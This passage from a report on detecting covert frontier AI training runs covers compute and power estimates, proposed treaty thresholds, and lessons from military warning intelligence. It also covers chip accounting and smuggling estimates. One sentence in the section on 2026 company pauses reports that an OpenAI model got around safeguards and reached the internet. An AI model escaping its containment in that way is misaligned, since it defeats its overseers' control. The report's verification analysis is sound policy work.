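# Indicators for detecting covert frontier AI training runs and the problem of false alarms

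## What a covert frontier training run is and who would look for one

A frontier training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability of its time. The run is covert when its operator hides it from the party trying to monitor it. The operator might be a state that has signed an agreement limiting such runs, a government hoping to surprise a rival, or a company that has not told its regulator about the run.

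Interest in detecting such runs grew out of proposals for international agreements on AI. Wasil, Reed and colleagues argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that states are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably check, and that a good check gives warning before a violator has gained any real advantage. An outsider rarely sees the computation itself, but may see a large order of chips, a new power line or a building with too much cooling for its size. Such observations are indicators, meaning events or conditions that are more likely if someone is preparing or carrying out a covert run than if nobody is.

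### What goes into a run

To train a model, a developer passes data (text, computer code, images) through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and the program corrects those numbers slightly after each batch. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which specialised chips perform. Analysts express the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip, whatever chips the cluster holds. The chips need a data center with a large electricity supply, cooling, and cabling fast enough for thousands of them to work on one model. The developer also needs skilled staff to write the software and restart the job when hardware fails.

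Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pre-training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the slowest and most expensive stage, and the one that gives a model its basic abilities. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Either stage counts as a frontier training run if it produces a model at or near the highest level of capability.

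A monitor can usefully divide a covert run into preparation, execution and the finished model. Preparation can take months or years, as the operator buys chips, builds or rents a site, secures power, hires people and gathers data. Much of this leaves traces, though an ordinary cloud business leaves very similar ones. Execution is the computation itself, which takes days, weeks or months. The finished model is a file of weights that its owner can copy and move, and outsiders may notice it only when somebody uses it. Evidence from this stage may be the most direct, but it comes too late to prevent the run.

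A covert run can take place in a known data center if the operator gives a false account of what its chips are doing, which is why Wasil and colleagues separate unauthorised data centers from unauthorised training runs. A run can also be split across sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and that a state under a ban would have good reason to try it.

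### From FLOP to days and megawatts

The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. One such operation is a FLOP. How long a run lasts follows from a short formula:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the cluster achieves. It is less than one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

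A training run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days, assuming round figures of 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip and 40% utilisation. The cluster would perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so the run would need 2.5 million seconds. It would take about 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, or one kilowatt per chip. A more generous allowance of 1.3 kilowatts per chip, to cover the rest of the server and the cooling, gives 13 MW.

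| Number of H100s | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 289 days | 1 to 1.3 MW |
| 10,000 | about 29 days | 10 to 13 MW |
| 100,000 | about 2.9 days | 100 to 130 MW |

The total energy is similar in every row, at roughly 7 to 9 gigawatt-hours, so an operator hiding a run can trade cluster size against training time. A thousand chips draw little enough power to pass for an ordinary commercial customer, but the operator must keep them hidden for more than nine months. A hundred thousand chips finish in about three days but need a facility that is very hard to overlook. Real runs depart somewhat from the table because utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow and the formula leaves out failed attempts and preliminary experiments.

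An analyst can also work backwards from the energy a site consumes to estimate the FLOP it could have performed. Wasil and colleagues suggest this but caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

The 10^25 FLOP example no longer represents the frontier well. Wasil and colleagues gave that figure as the approximate size of the training runs for the most powerful systems of 2024. A run a hundred times larger, at 10^27 FLOP, would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 289 days.

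### Three situations in which someone would look

Most of the technical literature concerns monitoring under an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart, for example, describe a hypothetical bilateral deal in which the governments of the United States and China each check the other's compliance. The parties would declare their chips and data centers and admit inspectors. They might also allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. These measures would give the monitor a lot of information, but its opponent would be a state with ample money and a professional intelligence service. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that verifying many such agreements was likely feasible, even at short notice, given strong political will, but that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed first needed years of research and development. Inspectors could start counting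 chips and installing cameras at once if the host let them in.

Without an agreement, a state watching a rival has no declarations to compare with what it sees and no right to visit sites. It must rely on national technical means, meaning its own satellites, interception and other sensors. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly to include customs records, financial intelligence and informants. Even some remote methods depend on the rival's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aircraft need access to the airspace and power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, while satellites need neither. With no agreement in place, the rival breaks no rule by training in secret. The watching state wants warning of a jump in capability, and a mistaken warning may lead it to speed up its own programme or even consider sabotage.

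A regulator enforcing domestic rules has, in principle, the easiest position. With the right statute it can demand records, question employees and obtain electricity data, and Scher and Thiergart note that many of the methods designed for treaties would also work for domestic enforcement. The suspect is a company that usually operates well-known data centers full of legitimate work, so the regulator can usually find the building but still has to establish what the chips inside it were doing.

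### The limits on paper and the limits in force

An agreement or a law needs a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a run must be declared, licensed or stopped. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals bearing on international agreements and found that four give a numerical threshold. The four, all from 2025, are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column below gives the formula's result for each prohibited size.

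| Proposal | Prohibited above | Monitored or licensed above | Limits on a cluster's size or speed | Time to reach the prohibited size on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP (monitored) | monitored above 16 H100s | 2.9 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | licensed above 10^17 FLOP per second, prohibited above 10^19 | 7.9 years |
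| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | licensed above 10^18 FLOP per second, prohibited above 10^20 | 7.9 years |

The amounts of training compute the two rules prohibit differ by a factor of a thousand, which changes what a monitor has to look for. Under the rule of Miotti and colleagues, the largest permitted cluster, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s at peak speed, would need nearly eight years to reach the forbidden total. Anyone trying to reach it sooner would also have to build a cluster larger than the rule allows, which would give the monitor a large target to look for. Under the rule of Scher and colleagues, a thousand chips drawing about 1 MW could reach the forbidden total in a month.

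Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computation that a dangerous capability requires, so even the higher ceilings may have to come down over time to keep covering the same capabilities.

None of these four proposals is in force. The European Union does have a binding rule, but it requires notification and does not forbid any run. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to pose systemic risk, according to the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission learns of an unreported model that poses systemic risk,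 it may designate it as such.

The words about what "becomes known" matter because a run on 100,000 H100s passes 10^25 FLOP in three days. If the notice period started only at the threshold, the notice could arrive after training had ended. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the duty extends to the planning stage, because developers allocate computing resources in advance and can forecast the total. The rule still depends on the provider's honesty.

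In the United States, the limits on frontier training that companies now advocate are further from becoming law. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offers what he calls an early outline of legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several companies signed in September 2026, contains a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary.

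### The company pauses of 2026

Three announcements in 2026 gave outsiders some practice in judging claims about training. In August, OpenAI said it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller-scale training continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, the company stopped training its most powerful models after one of them got around safeguards and reached the internet. It resumed on 1 October, The Insider reported in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Its CEO, Amodei, said no security incident prompted the decision, according to Lotz's *Anthropic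 CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That disclosure is real evidence, though it also comes from Anthropic.

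Physical signs would probably have helped little. UA.News notes that smaller research runs continued at Anthropic during the delay, and the company kept serving customers, so its data centers would have stayed hot and busy anyway. Six weeks is also long enough for a sizeable run. By the formula above, 10,000 H100s would complete 10^25 FLOP in just over four weeks.

People inside the company could do better. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, which he called "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Anthropic has since begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites commercial sensitivity as a reason for not publishing information about compute or training, and presents the evaluators' access as the substitute. A METR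 employee with this access could presumably tell whether pre-training had begun.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

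Anthropic's delay may have mattered little in any case. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. A treaty partner's claim to have stopped training would matter far more, and the government making it would have more to gain by lying and face less scrutiny from journalists and shareholders.

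### Two kinds of error

A monitor who relies on indicators can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning of a covert run when there is none, as when analysts flag a windowless building with a heavy, constant power draw that turns out to be a cryptocurrency mine. A miss, or false negative, is a covert run that raises no warning. With the same evidence, a monitor can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If analysts flag every building with large chillers, for example, they will miss few hidden data centers but will also flag many hospitals.

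The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of examined sites or projects that involve covert runs. That share is almost certainly tiny. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and perhaps one of them, or none, would be hosting a covert run at any given time. When so few sites host covert runs, even a test that is rarely wrong about any one site can produce mostly false alarms.

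## How covert AI training differs from visible military preparations

Intelligence services were looking for rare, well-hidden threats, mainly surprise attacks, long before anyone proposed limits on AI training. In about 1948, with Pearl Harbor a recent memory and the Soviet Union the likely enemy, American agencies began to list the steps a hostile state would take before going to war. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) explains how these indicator lists worked and why analysts who had them still missed attacks. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who specialised in warning for most of that time, wrote the original version in the early 1970s as a classified textbook.

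### How military warning works

In this method, analysts start from the attack and reason backwards. Before an army can attack, it has to supply its troops, move them or put them on alert, and receive an order. Analysts break each requirement into smaller steps that somebody might observe, and mobilisation alone can yield a dozen items. They draw the items from general logic and history, the rival's military doctrine, and what the rival did in its last real crisis. Grabo trusts observed behaviour more than theory, and she prefers crises that ended in war because the preparations were undoubtedly genuine.

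Preparations for war tend to stand out because peacetime exercises rehearse only part of a war plan. Before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, it called up supply units as well as combat units and took trucks and drivers out of the civilian economy at the height of the harvest. An army that expects casualties needs field hospitals, extra doctors and large stocks of blood and drugs, and civilians may notice the resulting shortages. Headquarters exchange more messages, and staffs may move to wartime command posts.

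An analyst can recognise such changes only by knowing the peacetime pattern. Indicator lists include both unusually intense exercises and a sudden stop to routine training. Intense, realistic exercises may rehearse a particular operation weeks or months away, whereas commanders who expect to fight soon recall their units from the training grounds.

A few military steps have very little peacetime use. Grabo's examples include laying mines in sea approaches, handing nuclear or chemical weapons to field commanders, and assigning interpreters and prisoner interrogators to front-line units. She claims that these can only be preparations for an offensive, which seems too strong, since a government that fears invasion might also mine its harbours.

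Even a huge mobilisation will probably involve only a small fraction of the steps on a full list of possible preparations, and intelligence services will see only some of those. The date of an attack is even harder to predict. Grabo cites research by Barton Whaley, who studied military deception, on 162 operations with a planned start date. About 44% started late and 5% early. The largest movements of troops and supplies also tend to finish well before the attack, so the last days can look calm. American analysts judged Soviet forces ready to invade Czechoslovakia around 1 August 1968, and their concern eased when nothing happened. The invasion began shortly before midnight on 20 August.

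### Capability and intent in three cases

Warning analysts separate what a rival could do from what it has decided to do. Troops, fuel and ammunition in position are evidence of capability, while an order, a leaked plan or a minister's threat is evidence of intent. Field commanders traditionally prepare for whatever the enemy can do rather than gamble on its intentions. Governments also want to know a rival's intentions, because rivals never do many of the things they could.

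Grabo argues that a large enough capability is itself evidence of intent. States seldom call up half a million reservists or move divisions across a continent for show, because there are cheaper ways to bluff. In the spring of 1944, the German high command could tell without a stolen plan that the armies gathering in Britain would cross the Channel. Her argument, which has a mixed record, depends on the preparations being expensive and disruptive and having no other good use.

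In autumn 1973, Egypt massed forces along the Suez Canal and Syria did the same near the Golan Heights. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* reports that Israeli intelligence took the Egyptian build-up for annual exercises and that Washington accepted Israel's view that war was unlikely. The evidence of capability was good, and there was also evidence of intent. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) quotes a CIA report of 29 September describing a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions on an 80-kilometre front. Brigade commanders already had their orders, and an earlier report had warned that the troops would move under the guise of training. Yet on 4 October, two days before Egypt and Syria attacked, the American agencies jointly judged a major war unlikely in the immediate future.

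The analysts had reasons for their mistake. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had threatened war repeatedly over two years without acting, and similar manoeuvres had ended peacefully. Analysts also doubted that Egypt and Syria would start a war they expected to lose. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, the agency's analysis did not explore whether leaders might risk defeat for a political purpose. Penney, a CIA historian, quotes a May 1973 estimate that included a similar idea, that if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences, but this did not change the forecast.

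Keeley (2023) adds in *NSA Was Right* that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had concluded by September that Egypt would attack in early October. If he is right, the United States had the evidence it needed and weighed it badly. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that Charles Allen, who helped write the 4 October assessment, later said he didn't know "why we didn't give more warning".

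Ten years later, the Soviet Union may have mistaken a real exercise for preparations for war. In November 1983, during the exercise Able Archer 83, NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, using new message formats and moving through the stages of alert up to a simulated nuclear strike. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack under a programme called RYaN, whose indicators included blood drives and lights on late in ministries. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

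NATO's capability hardly changed during Able Archer, since the weapons were there before and after the exercise. But the exercise imitated the steps NATO would take once it had decided to attack, so Soviet observers could have read it as evidence of intent. How seriously Moscow took the danger is still disputed. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not really expected war, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990 and thought the fear may well have been genuine.

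Russia's build-up around Ukraine shows both the strength and the weakness of inferring intent from capability. In the spring of 2021 Russia gathered roughly 100,000 troops near the border, called this a readiness check and then announced a withdrawal, but left much of the equipment behind. More troops arrived in the autumn. Satellite images and videos posted online showed armour and camps, and later field hospitals. In late January 2022 American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border. Russia again spoke of exercises, and on 15 February it announced that some units were going home. Three days later the United States estimated the force at 169,000 to 190,000, including Russian-backed separatists, and on 24 February Russia invaded.

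Hardly anyone disputed that Russia could attack, but governments disagreed about whether it would. The American and British governments warned publicly of an invasion. French intelligence doubted it, and General Thierry Burkhard, then France's chief of defence staff, later explained that his services had expected conquering Ukraine to take an enormous toll on Russia and thought Russia had other options. Analysts had reasoned similarly about Egypt in 1973. Someone who inferred intent from the size of the force would have been right in February 2022, but would probably have wrongly forecast an invasion in April 2021.

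Military exercises are visible, but their purpose remains hard to interpret. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists political signalling, coercion, deterrence and preparation for conflict as possible explanations for the large exercises China held around Taiwan in May 2024.

### Troops, centrifuges and chips

Uranium enrichment is a useful intermediate case between moving an army and training an AI model. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas fast enough to separate the isotopes, can produce both. Enriching uranium to 4.5% takes about three-quarters of the separation work needed to reach 90%, assuming the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. A civilian enrichment plant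 can therefore give its owner much of what a weapons programme needs.

| | Land invasion | Enriching uranium for a weapon | Covert training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from civilian activity | Mostly separate, though armies borrow trucks, trains and doctors | Shares its machines with reactor-fuel production, but few sites exist | Shares chips, buildings and staff with ordinary cloud and AI businesses |
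| Physical mass | Often more than 100,000 troops, with vehicles and supplies | One hall of centrifuges may be enough | About 10,000 H100s for 10^25 FLOP in a month, drawing 10 to 13 MW |
| Lead time | Days to months | Years to build a plant, then perhaps weeks or months from reactor fuel to weapons material | Often a year or more at a new site, perhaps days at an existing one |
| Steps with no innocent explanation | A few, mostly late | Enrichment to 90%, apart from some naval and research reactor fuel | Probably none visible from outside |
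| Outward change when the act begins | Unmistakable | Slight, but inspectors can take samples | Slight or none |
| Can the result be moved or copied? | Troops can move, but remain visible | It can be moved, not copied | It can be moved and copied |

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to compare AI computing with missile silos and fermenters. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The article places AI computing somewhere between the two because a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is recognisable as an industrial plant but can do permitted and prohibited work on the same machines.

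Some AI preparations are arguably easier to see than a troop movement. A data center for tens of thousands of chips usually takes many months or years to plan, build and connect to power, and it stays in one place. An army can move by night, and in 1956 the Soviet Union prepared its intervention in Hungary within days. The most advanced chips also come from very few suppliers. A state that wants many of them has to buy them, smuggle them or develop its own industry, each of which takes time.

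The monitor loses most of this advantage if the operator already owns a suitable data center. The operator can switch a cluster from serving customers one day to training a model the next by changing the software it runs. Not every cluster is suitable, because training one large model requires faster connections between chips than serving customers usually does, but a large AI company probably has some that are.

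The operator still has to divert computing power from other uses, much as the Soviet army took trucks from the harvest, and customers might notice slower service. But the disruption could be small. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about a month using a tenth of them, which may be no more than it already sets aside for research.

Spending is therefore much weaker evidence of intent in AI than in military preparations. A government that keeps 150,000 troops on a border pays heavily and gets little back unless it attacks or the other side gives way, whereas a company that buys 100,000 chips can rent them out. The size of the company's cluster limits the training run it could carry out, but is very weak evidence that it plans a forbidden one.

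Concealment could be better evidence of intent. A commercial cloud business has little reason to put a data center underground or buy its chips through a chain of shell companies, and Grabo counts the sudden use of extraordinary camouflage among the most telling military signs. But governments also hide computers they use for codebreaking, intelligence analysis and weapons design, and an agreement that limited only large training runs might permit all of that work. Uranium enrichment leaves more specific evidence. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and use the microscopic particles it picks up to determine how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

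Covert AI training is also easier to explain away. In 1968 the Soviet Union presented its mobilisation as a supply exercise and published an elaborate scenario for it. Much American reporting repeated the description, although no real exercise was taking place. A data center operator can usually give an explanation that is mostly true, by saying that its chips serve customers and omitting that some of them are used for covert training at night.

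An invasion shows whether analysts were right to expect one. A covert training run in a busy data center may start without any visible event. Instruments inside the building may be able to distinguish training from other work, but if nobody has access to them, a missed run can go unnoticed until someone uses the model, and perhaps even after that.

Once a covert training run has finished, there may be little left to stop. An invaded country can fight back, and inspectors can seal enriched uranium or supervise its dilution. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive, so its owner could hand over one copy and keep another. Using the model on a large scale still takes many chips, so a monitor could try to restrict the computing available to run it.

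### What carries over from the military method

Reasoning backwards from the necessary steps works well when an operator has to obtain chips and electricity for a new site. It gives much less warning when the operator already has them for a legitimate business.

Estimates of AI training capability could be more accurate than estimates of military capability. A monitor that knows how many chips a site holds can use the formula for training time to estimate the largest run possible there. Military analysts seldom had anything so exact. Grabo recalls that American intelligence greatly overestimated Soviet missile forces in the 1950s and underestimated Soviet ground forces, quite likely by a third or more. But the AI estimate depends on an accurate chip count, and a single run might use several sites.

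A new data center becomes quiet before training starts, much like the calm before an attack. Construction involves cranes, trucks and deliveries of heavy equipment, but most of this activity has ended by the time the chips are running. Monitors who turned their attention elsewhere when the site became quiet would do so just as training became possible.

Military experience also shows the danger of waiting for proof. In the summer of 1950, American intelligence received reports of Chinese troops moving north towards Manchuria, which borders Korea. The analysts who kept the official record of foreign forces would not add units they could not identify, which by Grabo's account delayed warning of the build-up by at least six weeks. A sizeable training run could finish in less time. A monitor that waited to identify the model before raising a concern would often be too late, but raising concerns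 on weaker evidence would produce more false alarms.

The experience behind military indicator lists is the hardest part to transfer to AI monitoring. Analysts revised their Soviet indicators after the invasion of Czechoslovakia because they had seen a real mobilisation. As far as is publicly known, no monitor has yet uncovered a covert frontier run, and a monitor that wrongly clears a site may never discover its mistake. For now, the indicators have to come from technical reasoning and from how developers train models openly. An operator hiding a run will avoid as many of those developers' habits as it can, but it still needs chips, money and skilled people.

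## Signs in chip supply, money and people

A covert operator has to find chips, money and staff in markets where others keep records. Chipmakers report sales, customs officers log shipments, banks record payments and employees talk about their work. The lead times below are rough estimates, counted back from the start of training.

| Sign | Lead time | Who can collect it | Commonest explanation other than a covert run |
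|---|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from the accounts | Weeks to a few months | Researchers using company reports; inspectors at chip factories | A small cloud company that nobody has tracked |
| Unusual customs entries or public tenders | Weeks to months | Customs agencies; anyone, where records are public | A new data center market, or buying ahead of a rule change |
| Smuggled chips | Weeks to months | Prosecutors, journalists, the chip seller | Companies evading export controls for ordinary commercial work |
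| Payments through shell companies | Months | Banks and financial regulators | Project finance and tax planning |
| Orders for transformers and large chillers | Often a year or more | Equipment makers and utilities | A factory, a hospital or an ordinary data center |
| Recruitment | Months to a year or more | Anyone reading job advertisements; visa offices; intelligence agencies | Normal hiring in a growing industry |
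| Researchers who stop publishing | Months to years | Anyone who follows the literature | Commercial secrecy or a new job |
| Reports from insiders | Any time from planning until after the run | Regulators, treaty bodies, intelligence agencies | An employee has misunderstood a permitted secret project |

### Counting the world's chips

In chip accounting, a monitor estimates how many AI chips exist, subtracts those with known owners, and treats the remainder as the most that anyone could be hiding. This is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. With access to the factories, inspectors could count processors, memory and finished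 packages separately and check whether the totals agree.

Without that access, researchers work from companies' financial reports. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI hardware, estimates the number of chips sold from chipmakers' revenue and prices. It converts these counts to H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. It then assigns chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Nvidia, for instance, has said several times that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue.

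Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, which run to the end of 2025:

20.2 million in total − 15.7 million traced to an owning company = 4.5 million

4.5 million ≈ 1.12 million attributed to China + 3.36 million with other owners

The units called chips are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

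Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The lower figure is their judgement, and they show no calculation for it.

A million H100s in one cluster could complete 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposed agreements, in about 29 days. Such a cluster would draw at least a gigawatt and would be very hard to hide. But 1% of the remainder could complete 10^25 FLOP in the same time. The accounts therefore make it unlikely that a hidden operator has as much computing power as Google, but the remainder is more than enough for a run that breaks one of the stricter limits.

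Even the figure of one million is uncertain, because it is a small difference between large estimates. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which is wider than the one million remainder.

The stock has also grown a lot since the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity have increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a tenth of all the computing power in the 2025 account. If the share without a traced owner stays at 22%, untraced computing power will grow as fast as the total.

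### Why an untraced chip is not a hidden chip

A chip is untraced when researchers cannot name its owner, and most such owners are probably not hiding. Epoch AI estimates that owners it does not list separately hold roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, and thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may hold most of that. Many of these companies probably serve the national projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Tesla had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025, which would look alarming if the company had not disclosed it.

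Other chips are between the factory and the data center. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the finished cluster may start work weeks or months later. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a large cloud company, had about 79,000 chips waiting for electricity at the end of 2025. An analyst comparing deliveries with working data centers would count those chips as missing. A count at the factory would also include unsold stock, which Epoch AI leaves out of its totals. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

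The 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China are not linked to any named company, so a monitor worried about a covert Chinese run could hardly treat them as accounted for. That figure also leaves out smuggled chips, which are probably among the 3.36 million with other owners.

Tracing a chip to its owner also does not rule out its use in a covert training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a newer dataset that estimates use by five leading developers, but a covert customer would not appear under its own name.

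A covert run might not show up in the accounts if it used chips in a known data center. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there and then take the models home. American export rules have generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so this may have been legal. But a covert operator could do the same, and every chip would stay where its registered owner had installed it. The upper bound therefore applies to unknown clusters but not to covert runs in known ones.

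Chip accounts also give little time to react. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's typical delay between buying and installing chips fell from about three months in early 2025 to five weeks by the end of the year. By the time a supplier publishes its quarterly revenue, the chips may already be running.

### Customs records and smuggling

Customs records can reveal a shipment before the next company accounts appear. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI chips far above what a region's declared data centres need. They cite the US Blue Lantern programme as a precedent, in which officials check buyers of defence equipment before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. For AI chips, the check after delivery matters most, because a diverted server's paperwork may be in order until the server arrives.

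Governments in transit countries are often best placed to see where chips go, so their cooperation is valuable. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received. Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted to be sure that servers reached their intended data centers and did not "suddenly move to another ship".

Analysts can also compare two countries' records of the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. But a server that travels through Hong Kong can create a gap even when both countries report honestly, because importers often record where goods were made, while exporters record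 where they think the goods are going.

Sudden surges in exports are just as ambiguous. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier. Tom's Hardware considered whether Malaysia was becoming a smuggling route or a center for cloud computing, and noted that buyers were hurrying to get hardware before a new American export rule took effect.

Public tenders can show who bought restricted chips, but they seem to reveal little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, often as part of much larger contracts. It also identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate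 the trade, which seems right.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate starts from public allegations covering almost 300,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was sending it on to China. In another case, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

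To estimate a total from the known cases, the researchers had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Their central guess was 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so they counted each detected chip as four. At 10% it would count as ten, and at 80% as little more than one. Their second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle, and gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. Both ranges are so wide that the closeness of the medians is only weak confirmation.

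Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs and production data to estimate that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 is in China, whereas the ownership estimate puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. Smuggled chips, at about 3% of the world total, would explain much of the difference. This is only a rough check, because one estimate is of location and the other of ownership, and they cover different periods.

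Hundreds of thousands of chips can leave legitimate channels without anyone noticing in time, but not every smuggled chip is a sign of a covert training run. Sellers in China described customers ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and most buyers probably want them for commercial work. Ten thousand smuggled chips going to one address would be much more worrying.

### Payments, shell companies and heavy equipment

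Money launderers, like operators of covert training runs, try to hide a few illegal transactions among millions of ordinary ones. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to find out who really owns a corporate customer, watch for unusual patterns and report suspicious transactions to the government. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks similarly flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, and that analysts compare the reports with customs data.

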